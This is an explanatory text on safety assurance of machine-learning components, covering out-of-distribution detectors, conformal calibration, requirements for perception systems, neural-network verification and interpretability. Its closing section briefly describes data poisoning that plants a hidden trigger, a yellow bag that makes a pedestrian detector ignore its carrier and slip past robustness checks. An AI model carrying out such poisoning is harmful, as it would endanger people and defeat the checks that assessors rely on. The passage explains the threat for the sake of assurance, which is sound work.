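Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review by Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), covers dozens of methods. Most of them differ only in how they score an input's difference from the training data.

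### Three ways to score an input

One score comes from an autoencoder, the kind of network that compressed the digit images in the coverage experiment. If E is the part that compresses an image and D the part that rebuilds it, the reconstruction error of an input x is:

r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

An autoencoder's reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. Engineers train the autoencoder to minimise this error on the training images, so a large error suggests that the input is unlike them. Small details such as a distant pedestrian hardly affect the sum, and Hodge and colleagues report that the method is also less accurate near the edge of the training distribution.

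The Mahalanobis distance compares features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers in a network's last internal layer, just before it chooses a label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the usual form:

d(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average list for training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Dividing by Σ gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that normally varies little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input that differs from the average by 5 units in just one feature scores 25 if it is the first feature and 0.25 if it is the second.

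A score of 25 means little by itself. A conformal p-value shows how unusual it is. Engineers set aside n familiar inputs that they did not use in training, called the calibration set, and calculate their scores. For a new input with score s:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

With 999 calibration images, a new image that scores higher than all but 11 of them has a p-value of 12/1,000, or 0.012. A system that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.05 or less would raise one here.

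### What the conformal guarantee covers

If a new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, the chance that its p-value is α or less is at most α. When its score is ranked with the 999 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the 50 highest, which are the scores with p-values of 0.05 or less. The argument works for any score and any network, and requires only that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

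The guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar inputs. Even a score chosen at random would satisfy it, by flagging 5% of all inputs, whether familiar or unfamiliar. The guarantee also does not limit how often the model is wrong when there is no alarm.

The limit on false alarms is also an average over all familiar inputs and all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With a single calibration set of 999 inputs, the true rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The rate could be much higher for a group with unusual scores, such as night landings. Images from one landing are not exchangeable with images from other landings, so false alarms will tend to come in bursts.

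Engineers may want the detector to recalibrate itself as conditions drift. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that this is risky if nobody labels the new inputs. A rise in recent scores could mean that familiar inputs have drifted harmlessly, or that some inputs are unfamiliar but score like the most unusual familiar ones. The paper constructs a case in which both explanations produce exactly the same scores, so no procedure can tell them apart without labels.

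Raising the threshold can make a detector miss many unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that the second explanation is true and 10% of recent inputs are unfamiliar, all scoring above the old threshold. The old detector would have flagged all of these unfamiliar inputs, but a detector that raises its threshold to keep alarms at 5% of all inputs will flag only about 34% of the unfamiliar ones.

### Checking for smooth change over time

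Rushby's second run-time check flags results that change implausibly between camera frames, as when the stop sign was briefly identified as a birdcage. It needs no description of the training data, and it can catch errors on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones.

Comparing a network's outputs across successive images works best when the errors in those images are unrelated. If a classifier misreads 1% of images independently, a majority vote over three images is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But successive images usually share the same light, angle and dirt on the lens. If a network misreads a faded sign the same way every time, its outputs are consistent and comparing them does not reveal the error.

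Jha and colleagues describe how inconsistent labels contributed to the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in March 2018. Between 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car's sensor systems switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never worked out where she was going. A check for abrupt label changes could have raised an alarm seconds earlier, but it would have helped only if the car had then responded sensibly.

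Jha and colleagues propose having the system predict what its sensors will report next and measure the prediction error. A large error might mean that the software has misread an image or that a pedestrian really has stepped into the road, so the system can't just discard surprising readings.

An alarm can also lower confidence gradually instead of triggering an immediate fallback. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxis by camera. A probabilistic model links the aircraft's successive positions and gives the probability that it is within two metres of the centre line. When a detector flags an image as unfamiliar, that image no longer counts as good evidence of position in the model, so a run of unfamiliar images could stop the aircraft even though a single one need not.

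### Most alarms will be false

Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs:

| | Inputs | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,090 | 94,910 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real, and 5% of the unfamiliar inputs still pass without an alarm. Xwing's airline, with 400 flights a week and one check per approach, would get about 20 false alarms a week and one real alarm every two or three weeks. Pilots or remote operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

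Rushby notes that false alarms can also be dangerous in themselves. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause a crash. With these figures, and assuming the model is safe on familiar inputs, the detector reduces overall risk only if continuing with an unfamiliar input is at least 54 times as dangerous as the fallback. An aborted landing might meet that condition, but sudden braking in fast traffic might not.

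Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real. Engineers can do this by raising the threshold, but then more unfamiliar inputs go undetected. They can also wait for several alarms in a row, which delays the response. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for learned control systems, finds that the best detector can depend on whether engineers care most about overall ranking, false alarms or delay. Engineers therefore have to decide which of these matters most for their system before choosing a detector.

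### How well detectors perform

The detector in that example is better than most real ones. Image researchers usually set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images raise an alarm, then report the share of unfamiliar images that raise no alarm. They call this share the false positive rate because they count familiar images as "positives". *OOD-RL-Bench* uses the same name for the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm, so a reader has to check which error a reported rate measures.

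Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed more than three million small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. They trained networks to recognise particular foods, such as types of almond or wheat, and tested 22 detectors on everything else. The best detector overall, called GRAM, uses patterns of activity in the network's intermediate layers. On average it let through these shares of unfamiliar images:

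| Unfamiliar images | Passed, with 5% false alarms | Passed, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| Non-food items, such as glass and stones | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Unrelated photographs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simulated camera and data faults | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Krumpl and colleagues include the stricter setting because a factory usually can't afford to throw away 5% of its good products. They also warn against relying on AUROC, a popular summary score. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. GRAM's AUROC for non-food items is 94%, yet it lets more than a third of them through at the stricter setting. In the almond task, even with 5% false alarms, it passed 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

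Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, made a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 images that did not belong to any of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. With 5% false alarms, every detector they tried let through at least 51% of these images. One strong classifier let through 65%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO, a recent benchmark, and 1.2% on a set of plants. For each set, the researchers reported the best result from 21 detectors, but an engineer facing unknown inputs could not choose a detector this way.

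The 655 images are deliberately difficult, having already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they probably exaggerate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use. The same study also tested models that can compare an image with written names, by giving them names of things outside the 1,000 classes. When a language model suggested the names, the best system still wrongly accepted 51% of the images. When the researchers supplied the correct names, it wrongly accepted only 6%. This improvement depended on somebody naming the unfamiliar objects in advance, and engineers face the same difficulty when they list situations to measure coverage.

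Results on whole images may also overstate the performance of a system that has to find objects within them. A detector that scores only the objects a network has found cannot flag an object the network missed. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detection, therefore also counts the unknown objects that a system misses.

### Why unfamiliar inputs get familiar scores

Li and colleagues argue that these failures are inherent in the methods. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate them, and an aeroplane may have some of those features. In one experiment they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

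To find out how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with a very large model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set was more than five percentage points below perfect. They call this error irreducible for any method that uses the features. That may be too strong, because their classifier was linear, and a more complex one might separate some of the remaining images. They also found, and this is harder to dispute, that choosing the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

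Detectors based on the network's own uncertainty have a different problem, which is that uncertainty about the label does not show whether the input is unfamiliar. A network may assign low confidence to a familiar photograph that contains two objects, and high confidence to a striped pattern that belongs to none of its classes. Combining several networks does not solve this, because differences between their predictions still reflect uncertainty about which familiar label is right. As the training data grow, these predictions tend to become more similar, including on unfamiliar inputs.

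Researchers have repeatedly found that generative models rate some unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones, even though these models seem better suited to the task because they learn how likely each input is under the training distribution. Li and colleagues trained several on photographs of faces, and those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting other images. A diffusion transformer, a modern type of image generator, also failed badly as a detector.

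Part of the explanation is that the most likely single input may be nothing like a typical one. If 1,000 independent numbers are drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, the most likely list is all zeros, but real lists almost always lie about 32 units away from it. Similarly, a generative model may give a blank grey image a higher likelihood than any photograph in its training data. Engineers can look for inputs that are untypical instead of unlikely, but they must choose what counts as typical, and that choice affects which inputs raise an alarm.

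### What such detectors can learn in principle

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They prove that it can't do so in general if the two kinds of input overlap, and that detection can remain impossible even without overlap. They conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

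Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the second result by showing that no algorithm can succeed for every pair of non-overlapping distributions, even with no limit on the number of examples it can request. This is because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many definitions of a familiar input.

A system can detect unfamiliar inputs if every one of them lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar input. It can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects familiar inputs less often as training examples are added.

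This is close to what Rushby proposed, and it gives an assessor something definite to check. But the gap may not exist. Fog, for example, thickens gradually, so there is no clear distance between the light fog in the training data and the dense fog missing from it. Distance in pixels is also a poor guide to danger, because a small movement of the camera can change more pixels than a child stepping into the road. The theorems do not rule out useful detectors, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data are easier to handle than the worst case. An assurance case would need evidence that this is true of the system being assessed.

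### Unfamiliar is different from wrong

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still miss many of a model's errors. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that domain but may appear in too few training images. A third sign may be well represented in the data, so the detector would not flag it, but the network may still have failed to learn it.

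A model can also handle unfamiliar inputs correctly. Hodge and colleagues mention a robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is new to it but makes no difference to the task, so stopping the robot would be a mistake. Detectors that consider only the features relevant to the task would avoid some of these false alarms, but somebody has to decide which features those are.

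Improving detection can make a model less accurate when familiar inputs change. Li and colleagues trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. That loss could outweigh the better detection for a camera that must keep working in drizzle.

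Engineers who want to avoid errors can try to estimate the likely error directly. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) does this for the taxiing network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown quantity and gives a range of uncertainty. The prediction is based on the network's errors on similar images, so it can warn of a familiar kind of image on which the network does badly. High uncertainty about a photograph of two objects is a false alarm by Li and colleagues' standard, but a safety engineer may want to know about it. The estimate still depends on labelled examples and is least reliable where there are few of them.

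### Who checks the detector?

Rushby proposes a second, "trustworthy" learning system. But that system also gets its behaviour from data, and it has no specification of what should count as unfamiliar. Jha and colleagues raise the same objection to learned monitors in general. A monitor that uses machine learning presents the same assurance problem as the main system, and it will probably have had less development and testing.

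A detector needs assurance evidence too, but parts of it can be simpler than the network it monitors. The formula for Mahalanobis distance is short, and engineers can specify, test and review the code that calculates it as they would other software. They can also measure the detector's false alarms on familiar inputs. But they cannot review the features in the same way, because these come from the network itself. If the network gives a wood pellet the features of an almond, it will misclassify the pellet and the detector will accept it. Both failures have the same cause, so an assessor can't multiply the two failure rates as if they were independent.

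Jha and colleagues consider it prudent to use such detectors but think they "do not contribute greatly to assurance". They add that an attacker can often defeat the detectors.

In the earlier example of Xwing's recordings, an estimated 0.3% of approaches were of types missing from the recordings. If the runway network failed on all of them, a detector would have to catch 29 out of 30 to bring missed runways down to 1 in 10,000, and that would leave no allowance for failures on familiar approaches. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would require testing the detector on about 90 unfamiliar approaches and having it catch them all.

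Xwing could get some evidence of this kind from its own data. Ninety types of approach occurred only once in the example, so engineers could remove each in turn, rebuild the network and the detector without it, and check whether the detector flags it. Types seen only once are a reasonable stand-in for types not yet seen, by the same reasoning as the Good–Turing estimate. The test would take a lot of computation and, like the estimate, would not cover differences that nobody recorded.

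An engineer can claim more for a detector in an assurance case when the problems are specific and foreseeable. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing a measurable requirement for the detector, with stated rates for missed detections and false alarms. For camera faults, an engineer could require it to catch 97% with no more than 1% false alarms, which GRAM achieved on average in the sorting experiments. The evidence would apply only to the faults tested and to that version of the network, since retraining changes the features. It would not justify the same figure for an unforeseen object.

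Even a detector that earns no numerical credit can help engineers improve the data. In the example with 5,090 alarms, engineers who review the flagged inputs will find unfamiliar ones about 19 times as often as they would by reviewing inputs at random. They can then add those situations to the training data or exclude them from the operational design domain.

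## Can the missing requirements and design be reconstructed?

An engineer who reviews the inputs flagged by a detector still has to decide what the right outputs would have been, and a learned component usually has no requirement that specifies them. Goodloe regards this lack of requirements as the main obstacle to assurance, because testing, formal proof and run-time checks all need an actionable specification. Goodloe advises concentrating on systems that have such specifications. Other researchers have tried to supply requirements for the rest, and to recover something like a design from the trained network.

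### Birds and aircraft

Goodloe's bird classifier has no specification apart from its examples, but engineers can write requirements for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its inputs are measurements such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and its output is one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An engineer can therefore require a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and define both conditions using numbers the system receives.

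Before training any networks, the designers had also calculated the best advice and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes.

Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that if developers can state exactly what software should do, machine learning is arguably the wrong choice for a safety-related system. Saving a large amount of memory is a fair reason for an exception when a table of correct outputs already exists. But engineers most want machine learning for perception, and there is no such table for camera images.

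### Reviewing the data as requirements

Aviation software has high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which tell programmers how to do it. Banks and Ashmore treat the training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements. They take the checks that DO-178C demands of low-level requirements and turn them into nine properties that an assessor should look for in the data:

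- a clear relation to the intent of the high-level requirements
- freedom from bias
- sufficient quantity and variety
- correct format and meaning
- examples of abnormal conditions as well as normal ones
- consistency between examples
- conformity to standards
- compatibility with the computer that will run the model
- verifiability

Their fictional example is a drone that lands on rough ground. A network has to decide whether the drone is in the air, approaching, landing or landed, using its airspeed and readings from accelerometers and a laser altimeter. In a very smooth landing on wet ground, the accelerometers register almost nothing and stray reflections may make the altimeter read high. The readings then look like those of a drone in flight, but the label is "landing". A reviewer who finds this contradiction learns that these sensors may not distinguish the two situations. More data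 of the same kind wouldn't help, and the designers may need to add a sensor.

The review can find real faults, but it can't turn a dataset into a specification. As *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) points out, a dataset doesn't define the correct outputs for inputs it doesn't contain. Banks and Ashmore offer the nine properties as a bare minimum.

### Stating part of what is required

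Salay and Czarnecki suggest writing down whatever can be written. A partial specification is a constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy, even though it doesn't determine the output completely. For a pedestrian detector, they give several kinds:

| Kind of constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | Anything standing upright with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian |
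| Necessary condition | A pedestrian is less than eight feet tall |
| Invariant | Moving the whole scene one pixel to the right does not change the answer |
| Context | A figure in a shop window may be a mannequin |

The sufficient condition leaves out wheelchair users, which is allowed because it only has to identify some pedestrians. Engineers can use such constraints to check the data, guide the training, test the finished model and monitor it in service.

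A computer must be able to evaluate the constraint, a difficulty Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines a pedestrian in terms of legs and heads, and nobody can specify a leg in pixels either. The height limit is easier to use, at least if a separate sensor measures the distance to the object.

Robustness avoids the grounding problem altogether, which helps to explain why so many researchers study it. In the version that Goodloe gives, a network N is locally robust at an input x₀ if:

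for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀)

Local robustness means that no change to the input smaller than δ changes the label. An engineer can check this property without knowing the correct label, so it doesn't establish that the network's label is right. If the network labels a cardinal as a hummingbird, the property requires the same wrong label for all nearby images.

### From a missed pedestrian to a threshold

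Requirements for perception can still be quite concrete. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in simulation. Its radar detects objects ahead, and a neural network decides from a camera image whether an object is a pedestrian. The developers derived a requirement for the network in four steps:

1. The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, who may die.
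2. The system must therefore brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. The network must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar shows less than four seconds to a collision.
4. In those cases it must reach 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres, and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres.

The four seconds have a physical basis, because the developers checked them against braking distances at different speeds. The 80-metre range is also consistent with the four seconds, since the car covers 78 metres in that time at 70 kilometres per hour, the maximum speed in its operational design domain.

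The 93% figure is less well founded. The developers took it from an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a guide to building safety cases for learned components, and then confirmed by testing that it was suitable for SMIRK. Neither step connects the figure with an acceptable number of collisions.

Another requirement covers runs of five images, which take half a second. In 99% of these runs, the network must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. If misses were independent and the network missed 7% of pedestrians, about 4% of runs would break this rule, against the permitted 1%. To comply, it could miss no more than about 3%. Because the thresholds are in writing, an engineer can find this mismatch before testing. Real misses tend to cluster, so fewer runs would fail, but the failing runs would include the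 pedestrians whom the car is most likely to hit.

### Tolerances measured on people

Another way to obtain a threshold is to measure what people can do. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change to an image should not affect a model's decision if it does not affect a person's. They showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second per image and asked whether there was a car. Some images were clear, and others had added frost, blur, noise or one of five other changes.

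The researchers scored each change to an image from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1. With frost, people's accuracy did not fall significantly until the score reached 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a model must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to that score as on clear images.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was extremely hard to pass. One standard network lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy on noisy images, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass with that much uncertainty, it would have had to score a full point higher on noisy images than on clear ones. It scored 99.5% on clear images, so it would have failed even with a perfect score on the noisy ones.

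Measured accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for the six models trained on ImageNet, and by 0.8 to 8 points for the seven trained on the small images of CIFAR-10.

The requirement is also relative to the model's own performance. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network complies because it recognises the same share of cars, one third, in clear and altered images. Engineers would therefore need a separate limit on errors in clear images. They would also have to repeat the experiment for their own cameras and scenes, because the tolerance for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers switched to CIFAR-10. Still, the tolerances come from people and are independent of the model under test, which is true of few other reconstructed requirements.

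### What a dataset leaves unsaid

Requirements engineers have a formula for how a specification relates to the world, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply to machine learning:

D, S ⊨ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The formula means that whenever the assumptions are true and the system meets its specification, the requirement is met. At Warsaw the software met S, but D included the false assumption that a landing promptly compresses the shock absorbers on both sides, so the aircraft did not meet R.

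With a learned component, the dataset replaces much of the specification (S), and nobody writes down the domain assumptions (D). Bennaceur and colleagues show the consequences in a simulated braking system whose detector was trained on general photographs. The car usually braked for adults but consistently failed to brake for children, who look small in the camera image. It also missed pedestrians in fog. The engineers had relied on two unwritten assumptions, that pedestrians look large enough to detect and that the air is clear.

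Writing these assumptions down lets engineers see that they call for different remedies. A manufacturer might reasonably exclude fog from the operational design domain if the car can detect fog. It can't exclude children, so it has to change S. When the researchers trained the detector further on 1,000 examples of children, the collision rate in the previously failing scenarios fell from 100% to zero in clear weather. They separately tested making the car brake gently whenever the detector was at least 30% confident. That left two collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 23%.

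Finding a failure is easier than explaining it. Bennaceur and colleagues also tried a larger detector, but the car still braked too late at short distances. They attributed this to the extra 1.6 milliseconds the larger detector took to process an image. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about two centimetres in that time, so the cause was probably something else.

Their method searches for failures only under conditions that somebody has included in the simulator. Like a coverage measure, it misses conditions that were left out, although each failure it finds can add an assumption to the list.

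### Inferring properties from data or behaviour

Goodloe hopes that mathematics can extract specifications directly from the data. Persistent homology, a technique from topology, treats each example as a point in space. A program links points that lie closer together than some distance, then gradually increases the distance and records which clusters, loops and holes appear and disappear. Features that last over a wide range of distances probably reflect real structure, while brief ones are probably noise.

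Goodloe argues that a trained model should respect the shape of the data, which would make that shape an actionable specification, and calls this "our best hope" for large datasets. For example, photographs taken while walking around a parked car should form a loop, because the last resembles the first. An engineer could then require a classifier to give every photograph in the loop the same label. This approach is still basic research. The shape of the data also can't show which label is right, and it includes accidents of how the data was collected. If every stop sign in the data is red, redness will look like part of the structure.

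Engineers can also infer properties from the trained network by running it on many inputs and looking for rules that its outputs always follow. They might find that a detector never reports a pedestrian above the horizon. Such a rule is useful after retraining, because a violation shows that the behaviour has changed. It is much weaker evidence that the original behaviour was right.

### Requirements drafted by language models

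Most knowledge about safe behaviour exists as prose, in regulations, manuals and accident reports. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using language models to turn this prose into formal requirements, treating every draft as a hypothesis. In TARGET, one system they describe, a language model translates traffic rules into a small formal language. Conventional software checks the result and turns it into driving scenarios for a simulator, so engineers can trace each test back to a rule.

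Zheng and colleagues want several checks on each draft:

- It must be well formed, with the right types of quantity in the right places.
- At least one possible behaviour must satisfy it.
- Somebody must be able to trace it to a system requirement.
- It must agree with how the system has been observed to behave.

Where possible, a verification tool then looks for counterexamples and returns them to the language model, which revises the draft. People review the result, and the record includes its source, assumptions and the checks it has passed.

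These checks would catch many bad drafts, but they are least able to show whether a draft matches what the system was meant to do. A language model that had read the Airbus design documents might have drafted the rule that the spoilers may rise once the shock absorbers are compressed. That rule is well formed, can be satisfied, is easy to trace and matches how the aircraft behaved, but it contains the fault that contributed to the Warsaw accident. To find the fault, somebody would still have had to ask what would happen in a light landing on one wheel.

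Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, explains that such questions are hard to automate because much of what people expect of a system is tacit and so leaves few traces in the documents from which language models learn. Shaw finds a similar pattern in research presented in 2026 on recovering software designs from code. AI tools largely recovered the modules and the connections between them, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led designers to that structure, even though the code was written by people who had reasons for their design.

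### Proving properties of a network

Without a readable design for a learned component, an assessor can instead try to prove properties of the network itself. Formal verification shows that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including untested ones.

The ACAS Xu networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we knew which of these two states each unit was in, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states to check. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

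Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids most of them:

1. It takes the negation of the property, such as "another aircraft is directly ahead and the advice is clear of conflict", and looks for an input that makes it true.
2. It ignores the ReLU rule at first and solves only the linear equations.
3. It finds units whose values break the ReLU rule and adjusts them one at a time.
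4. If a unit keeps causing trouble, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
5. It stops when it has found an input that violates the property, or has shown that none exists.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many of the 45 networks:

| Property | Required behaviour | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" keeps a good score | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 |
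| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3 and 4 | If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Held for all |
| 5 | If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6, 9 and 10 | The advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 each | Held |
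| 7 | If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8 | If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

Reluplex spent about 110 hours on property 1, and 50 hours on property 6 for a single network. Of 171 combinations of property and network, it proved that the property held in 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. However, it uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct answer.

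### What tools can verify in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare neural-network verification tools in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on what each layer can output, and divides the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. It accepts most common kinds of network, including the convolutional networks used for images and the transformers used in language models.

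The networks in the competition are also much larger than those of ACAS Xu. One set of problems uses VGGNet16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and another uses a vision transformer. A tool can enter a set without solving every problem in it, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to a proof's value, which depends heavily on the range of inputs the proof covers. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a proof can cover every encounter of a certain kind. A typical verification problem for an image classifier is whether one particular photograph keeps its label when its pixels change slightly. Even for the runway network, whose images are only 8 by 16 pixels, a proof that lets each pixel vary by 1% of its range in either direction covers about one part in 10²¹⁷ of all possible images.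 Nearly all the rest are meaningless noise, but nobody can identify the set of runway images without a specification of a runway.

Rounding is also still a problem. A tool may prove a property of the network in exact arithmetic, but the installed network rounds its numbers and may give a slightly different output. In 2026 the organisers tightened their rules because the earlier tolerance could in principle have let two contradictory answers both count as correct.

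Zheng and colleagues conclude that current tools can handle realistic networks, particularly those the size of networks used for control and perception in vehicles. They cite proofs about learned controllers combined with a model of the vehicle, including one for emergency braking. They advise against trying to verify a whole language model because its behaviour is so open-ended that the relevant properties are hard to state.

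The strongest result is possible when a complete specification exists. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) treated the lookup tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems as the specification and compared each network with every entry. The best designs reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a separate table can correct the rest. This establishes correctness at every point in the table, but not how the network behaves between those points.

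### Reading a network as a design

Proving that a network has a property doesn't explain how the network works. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how this lack of understanding affects the use of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. With a specification but no readable implementation, about 97% of the recommended testing methods still apply, compared with only 26% of the methods for verifying software by inspection, analysis or proof. Without a specification, about half of the methods in each group apply, even if the implementation is readable.

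Interpretability researchers try to make networks readable by looking for the concepts a network represents internally and the calculation that combines them. They can test an explanation by altering the parts of the network it covers and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reader who understands even part of a pedestrian detector may notice something wrong without any specification, because everyone is an expert on pedestrians.

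Katz and colleagues use a tiny network to illustrate their solver, and it also shows what reading a design can add. It has one input, v, and two hidden units:

output = max(0, v) + max(0, −v)

They describe this network as passing its input through unchanged, which is true for the inputs they consider, all between 0 and 1. But the network calculates the absolute value, so an input of −1 gives an output of 1. Anyone reading the formula would see this at once, though tests on positive numbers alone would never reveal it.

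Reading a network can also support a proof of its performance without running it. Suppose training had multiplied the two terms by 1.01 and 0.99. The output would differ from the absolute value by at most 1% of the input's magnitude, so the error would be at most 0.01 for every input between −1 and 1.

The same reasoning can guarantee a level of accuracy for a larger network if researchers can explain what each part contributes and limit the error from whatever they can't explain. But these limits add up, so if 300 units could each add an unexplained error of 0.01 to the output, the total could reach 3. That would make the guarantee worthless when the right answer lies between 0 and 1.

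Goodloe is sceptical about explanations as assurance evidence. Details of a network's internal operation help developers find faults, but Goodloe is unsure how they affect assurance. Explanations for users are meant to build trust, which people often misplace.

### Intent, correctness and hidden functions

Interpretability contributes differently to each of the three verification tasks. It can't establish intent, which depends on comparing a specification with the world. It can reveal that a network has learned the wrong thing, for example that a skin cancer classifier relies on surgical ink. For correctness, an assessor can compare a readable calculation with a specification, but only if a specification exists.

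Innocuity is the hardest test, because a network may contain a hidden function that nobody wanted. Banks and Ashmore warn of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a small part of the training data. Suppose an attacker has used it to make a detector ignore any pedestrian carrying a certain yellow bag. The detector does well on ordinary test images, which contain no such bags. It may also pass every robustness check, because those checks only cover changes to an image that are smaller than adding a bag.

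An explanation of the network may also miss the hidden function. If the bag appears in one image in a million, an explanation could correctly predict the output for 99.99% of images and still leave the function out completely. The behavior that the explanation leaves out matters most for innocuity.

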